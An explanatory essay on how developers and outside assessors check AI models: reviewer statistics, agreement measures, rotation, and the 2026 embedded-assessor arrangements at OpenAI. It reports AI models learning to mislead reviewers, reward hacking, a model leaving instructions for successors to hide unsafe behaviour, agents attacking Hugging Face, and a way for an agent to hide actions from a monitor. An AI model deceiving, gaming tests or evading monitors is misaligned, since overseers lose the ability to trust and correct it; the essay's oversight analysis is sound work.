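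A clean record on planted items means little unless there are plenty of them. A reviewer who misses 10% of bad answers has a 90% chance of catching each one, so the chance of catching all of them is

0.9^10 = 35% for 10 planted items

0.9^29 = 4.7% for 29 planted items

A reviewer has to catch 29 planted bad items without a miss before the developer can be fairly confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 10%. If the developer allows one miss, the test needs 46 bad items. At ten minutes each, 29 items take nearly five hours. If one item in ten is planted, the reviewer has to finish 290 items, which is more than a week's work. A developer with little time could pool the results to check the panel as a whole, although this could hide one careless reviewer among several good ones.

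Planted mistakes also have to resemble the candidate's own. Reviewers accepted 41% of the wrong answers to reading questions that Wen's model wrote before RLHF and 65% of those it wrote afterwards. A developer that planted mistakes from the model before RLHF would have estimated that reviewers missed 41% of wrong answers, when they were missing 65% of the candidate's.

Artificial mistakes can be even more misleading. Wen and colleagues found that a probe of models' internal activations was nearly perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF. The best items to plant are therefore the candidate model's own wrong answers, once slower experts or a much larger set of tests have exposed them.

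Jones and colleagues' results suggest telling reviewers how they did. Planted items are no longer useful tests once reviewers know the answers, so the developer can give feedback after each batch and then retire its planted items. The scores also help the developer decide how seriously to take a warning like the one OpenAI overruled before the GPT-4o release. A warning that a model seems off is harder to dismiss from a tester who has caught 28 of 29 planted faults.

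### Two reviewers and a third

A second reviewer, like the second detector in the first section, helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses a share m of bad answers, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a bad answer is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and independent errors, this is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

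| Correlation between misses | Bad answers that both reviewers miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Reviewers tend to share errors if they have the same instructions, background or deadline. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes a case in which Codex and Claude, made by rival companies, both told a programmer that Java 25 was the latest long-term release, although a human reviewer had confirmed that it was Java 21. Java 25 became a long-term release in September 2025, so the two may have judged an older file by later facts. Either way, the second reviewer's agreement was no extra evidence that the first was right.

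Even independent reviewers give limited protection against a model that has learned to persuade. At the error rates in Wen's first reading experiment, two independent reviewers would both accept 17% of wrong answers before RLHF and 42% after.

Rejecting every answer that either reviewer dislikes would also throw away good work. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes. If two reviewers were each that strict and judged independently, this rule would reject 54%. So when two reviewers disagree, a third should decide, with more time and without knowing who gave which verdict.

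Developers often report how often two reviewers agreed, but that figure can be high by chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag a random 1% of answers without reading any. They will agree about 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags an item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

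*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each of 1,258 runs involved reward hacking. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

In one of the three tasks the labels were coin flips, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn. On this task the judges agreed on 86.4% of runs, which still sounds high. But Claude flagged only 11.7% of the runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%, so chance alone would produce agreement on

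0.117 × 0.210 + 0.883 × 0.790 = 72.2%

Kappa is then (0.864 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = 0.51. The published figure is 0.52, and the difference probably comes from a few "unclear" verdicts. Prasad and colleagues think the judges disagreed about how much of a gain could be luck.

A high kappa doesn't mean the judges are right. People labelled 31 of the runs, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the judges' verdicts. On the 23 where the two judges agreed and the human label was clear, the judges matched the human label only 18 times. This isn't an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy, because the researchers chose hard cases on purpose, and the human labels may contain mistakes too.

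Still, the result suggests that the judges share errors on hard cases. Each matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, or 76%. If their errors were independent, a verdict on which both agreed would be right about 91% of the time. It was right 78% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. The third reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which the first two agreed.

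Low agreement sometimes means the question is too vague. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, Liang and colleagues asked people to identify kinds of misleading language, such as empty rhetoric. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was between 0.03 and 0.18, which is close to chance. A release decision shouldn't depend on a question that people answer so differently, at least until the developer has rewritten it.

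Some reviewers also contradict themselves. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer can find such raters by showing reviewers a few of the same items again some weeks later. It should set the exclusion rule before it sees the candidate's results; otherwise it could remove reviewers until the candidate passes.

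### Changing the reviewers

Reviewers can also get used to a model's style and stop noticing its habits, while the developer learns what they tend to approve. Rotating reviewers is the obvious remedy, but no study appears to have compared a rotating panel of AI reviewers with a fixed one. The closest evidence is a METR study in which maintainers judged several models' attempts at the same problem. They became neither stricter nor more lenient in later rounds, but the study was too short to show what happens over years of reviewing similar models.

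The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads the audit of a US public company to hand over the role after five years in a row. The rule is meant to keep partners from working with the same managers for so long that they stop questioning them.

Studies of such changes give mixed results. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors in China corrected companies' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found that American companies discovered more errors in past accounts after the partner changed, but found no change in how often new accounts contained errors.

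Experience also has value. Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found in *Audit Partner Tenure, Audit Firm Tenure, and Discretionary Accruals* that Taiwanese companies whose audit partner had served them longer made less use of the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to make results look better.

The comparison with AI review is loose, because an audit partner negotiates with the client, while a reviewer reads anonymous answers. But the Chinese result suggests that people may check more carefully when they know a successor will look at their work. A developer could get some of that benefit by telling reviewers that their replacements will recheck a sample of their last batch.

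Replacing reviewers a few at a time keeps some experience on the panel and makes results comparable over time. If a developer replaced everyone at once and approval fell from 80% to 72%, it couldn't tell whether the candidate was worse or the new reviewers were stricter. With a panel of 12, it could replace four people each quarter, so that nobody serves for more than nine months. New and continuing reviewers would judge the same 100 archived answers, and any gap in their approval rates would show how much stricter or more lenient the newcomers are.

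Reviewers who leave the panel can label training data, but they shouldn't return to the panel afterwards, because later models will have learned from their judgements.

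## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic, and what laws require

Even a developer that carefully rotates its reviewers still picks them, writes their instructions and decides what to do with their verdicts. Outside assessors take away some of that control. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by embedding assessors, meaning that outside researchers would work inside each company with its systems and records.

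### What a test of the finished model leaves out

METR had good access by the usual standard when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could query the finished model and a version without guardrails over the internet, read the raw chain of thought, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims (METR, 2026). METR's list of what it could access includes no training data or earlier versions of the model. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

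Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, gives three reasons why such tests fall short.

First, a model can do serious damage inside the company, often long before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity exercise, so a test of the final version would have come too late. Apollo also worries that a model could tamper with its successor. A mild precedent already exists. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

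The second reason is that much of the risk depends on the company rather than the model. An assessor who only sends prompts to a model can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use of it, or how staff respond to alarms.

Evaluation awareness is the third, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

A pass is also much weaker evidence when it follows earlier failures, as in the first section's example of a shared recipe. An assessor who receives only the final candidate can't tell whether there were earlier failures.

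Someone still has to test the final version, because it is the one the public will use, but outsiders don't always get to. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and reported that its own external testers could no longer get past them with any serious hacking request. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't run the tests it needed to confirm this.

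### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic chose Faculty, a British AI company, for the role.

OpenAI then began to define what it wanted from assessors, publishing four areas for testing and seven principles on 22 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but readers of the eventual report need to know whether the assessor tested the fix or took the company's word for it.

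A week later, executives of six companies signed a document at the White House that included a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that without uniform rules, assessors negotiate with much more powerful companies and may have conflicts of interest.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found flaws, including a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but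 METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell how much was missing. The assessors said they expected more transparency in future.

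Reuters had reported earlier that month that the companies worried assessors working on their premises might carry trade secrets to rivals. This is a real problem, because one of Apollo's arguments for using outside specialists is that they can spread their research effort across several developers instead of each company building its own team, and the same person may then see the training code of two competitors.

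During these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, who doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these talks were happening, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

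Outsiders don't have the details of what the dismissed staff shared, so they can't tell whether OpenAI punished a genuine breach or deterred useful cooperation. Either way, thezvi expects the dismissals to make other staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### What the four assessors can examine

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

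| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training code and data, reasoning and rewards from training runs, monitoring systems | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and claims |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, and monitoring records | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is still under discussion |
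| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Selected evaluations, results, models, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that Apollo will look for evidence against: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't provoke it, it never happened during internal use, and OpenAI would detect any reasoning behind it. Subversion here means a model's attempt to undermine its own or its successor's alignment or controls.

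Outsiders could never check the first claim before. Suppose a model switched off a monitor during training and received full marks because the task succeeded. That reward would be in the records Apollo can request, but a test of the finished model might never trigger the behaviour. Records of rewards and reasoning could also help an outsider check whether a grader had seen the chain of thought, which happened by accident at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

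Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo had already helped OpenAI stress-test its training against scheming. That experience makes Apollo better at finding flaws, but it also means Apollo will be assessing a line of work it contributed to.

METR may set its own priorities within the selected training run, but the amount of material will make the review difficult. If a model does something alarming in one transcript out of 100,000, a random sample needs about 300,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of including an example. One person spending five minutes on each would need more than 12 years of full-time work. METR will have to rely on OpenAI's monitoring records, which may have missed that behaviour, or on AI systems to read the transcripts.

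Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had a total of six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Apollo's six people over four months amount to about 24 person-months of work, so time should constrain them less.

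Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve the models. This could be very useful, but it makes Goodfire's work part of development, so OpenAI would need someone else's tests for the release decision. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, and mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

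The right to publish also varies. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer exercise. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

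Apollo has accepted a stricter rule about conversations with staff. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. This could matter a lot for detecting adaptive reuse, because the only evidence may be an engineer's memory that the team looked at the failures every Friday and adjusted the data. If that engineer tells Apollo, readers will learn about it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence.

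### Transluce and the release gate

Transluce, a non-profit, has the task that comes closest to checking whether OpenAI's release gate is independent of training. It will examine the tests themselves, particularly how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, sets out the terms.

The work begins in early December. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw chains of thought. They may review selected alignment evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

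Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

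A review of coverage could have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, because an outsider comparing the Model Spec with the list of tests would have had a good chance of noticing the gap. The review of quality could also cover whether OpenAI has trained against its tests, though Transluce's announcement doesn't list that question separately.

The transcripts would help answer it. GPT-6 Astra's system card, for example, doesn't explain how its two tests of honest reporting relate to training. Transluce could compare transcripts from training and from the evaluations to look for training tasks that closely resemble those tests. It would also need to know which results OpenAI's engineers had read between versions, and the published terms don't mention any log of that.

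OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, the assessment would include broader access to models and evaluations, and information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. The two organizations haven't settled the details.

That information is essential because independent tests protect a release decision only if the decision depends on them. Suppose a developer has 20 alignment tests. Its engineers have worked on the failures from eight of them, and nobody has acted on the results of the other 12. The old model failed 10% of the time on both groups. The new one fails 2.5% of the time on the eight and 8% on the 12. If the release rule is an average failure rate below 6%, the new model passes with 5.8%, even though it improved only slightly on the 12. An assessor might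 find nothing wrong with any of the 20 tests, because the fault is in the rule that averages them. To find it, the assessor has to look at how the release decision is made.

An assessor in that position should also ask which results have delayed a launch, and whether OpenAI trained on tasks resembling the failed test before trying again. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by seven weeks, would be the obvious case to examine.

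Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters more here, because findings about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, would stay private. The public would see results only for models that had passed the release tests. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version, so at least one body outside the management will be able to compare it with the public one.

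An assessor working inside the company also risks exposing its tests to the developer. Transluce is allowed to use some of its own tools and evaluations, but on OpenAI's devices and infrastructure. Its announcement doesn't cover whether OpenAI may keep those evaluations or train on them. Google's double-blind pilot protected the prompts but gave AVERI no view of training, which an embedded assessor can partly see. A developer could combine the two approaches by running the assessor's private tests in an enclave and showing it the training records on site.

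### Access like an employee's

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Several critics, including the three dismissed researchers, think OpenAI has gone back on Altman's promise. The researchers argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo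 must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

In October, METR had proposed a much wider review: a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than that proposal. thezvi's main objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still prefers these pilots to nothing, if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

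OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to talk to staff outside the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for key safety claims. The company says its rules balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments.

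OpenAI also had reasons to act quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its White House commitments, and that California had sued it that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Confidentiality justifies some of these limits better than others. A company can protect its trade secrets by redacting a report, and the assessor will still know what was removed and can warn readers that evidence is missing. Control over interviews limits what the assessor learns. An assessor who speaks only to approved staff may never hear that a team quietly tuned a test for three months, and so can't report it. Access to Slack could also help the assessor find this out, but it would expose far more unrelated business than a few interviews would.

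### What the Forum's letter and the laws demand

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for assessors, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September, two months before the agreements. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. Transluce's pilot meets some of the conditions.

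| Condition in the letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| No ownership by the developer, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all |
| Several assessors with different expertise, free to report disagreements | One of four organisations |
| Open methods and terms, with time-limited redactions to protect a few critical interests | Open terms, but OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information |
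| Direct communication with the board | Can raise concerns with the board's committee, which gets the full report |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | None described |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Well short of this |

The conditions cover who does the assessment and what they can access, but they don't require tests that the developer hasn't trained on. An assessor could meet all of them and still report a score on a public benchmark that had leaked into the training data years earlier. A competent assessor could discover the leak with the access demanded in the letter, which is a good reason to want that access. But an assessor who is short of time may not check for leaks.

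The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess each model for its most serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early enough for an evaluator and found nobody suitable.

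Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models for testing after release. They may not train on the inputs or outputs of those tests without the evaluators' permission, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. AVERI used encryption to prevent such training, whereas this ban relies on the developer to keep its word.

The Code doesn't guarantee an uncontaminated test. It lets evaluators use public benchmarks, and a developer can read an evaluator's findings and adjust its next model without training on the test prompts. Prompts can also enter the training data indirectly, for example through a website that reprints them. But the Code requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, and a contaminated test would be hard to defend as rigorous.

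Two California bills from 2025 focus on who may assess AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That could encourage outside assessment, but it would also give developers a financial reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which might discourage leniency. In those versions, both bills leave it to the assessor to find out whether a developer has trained on the test.
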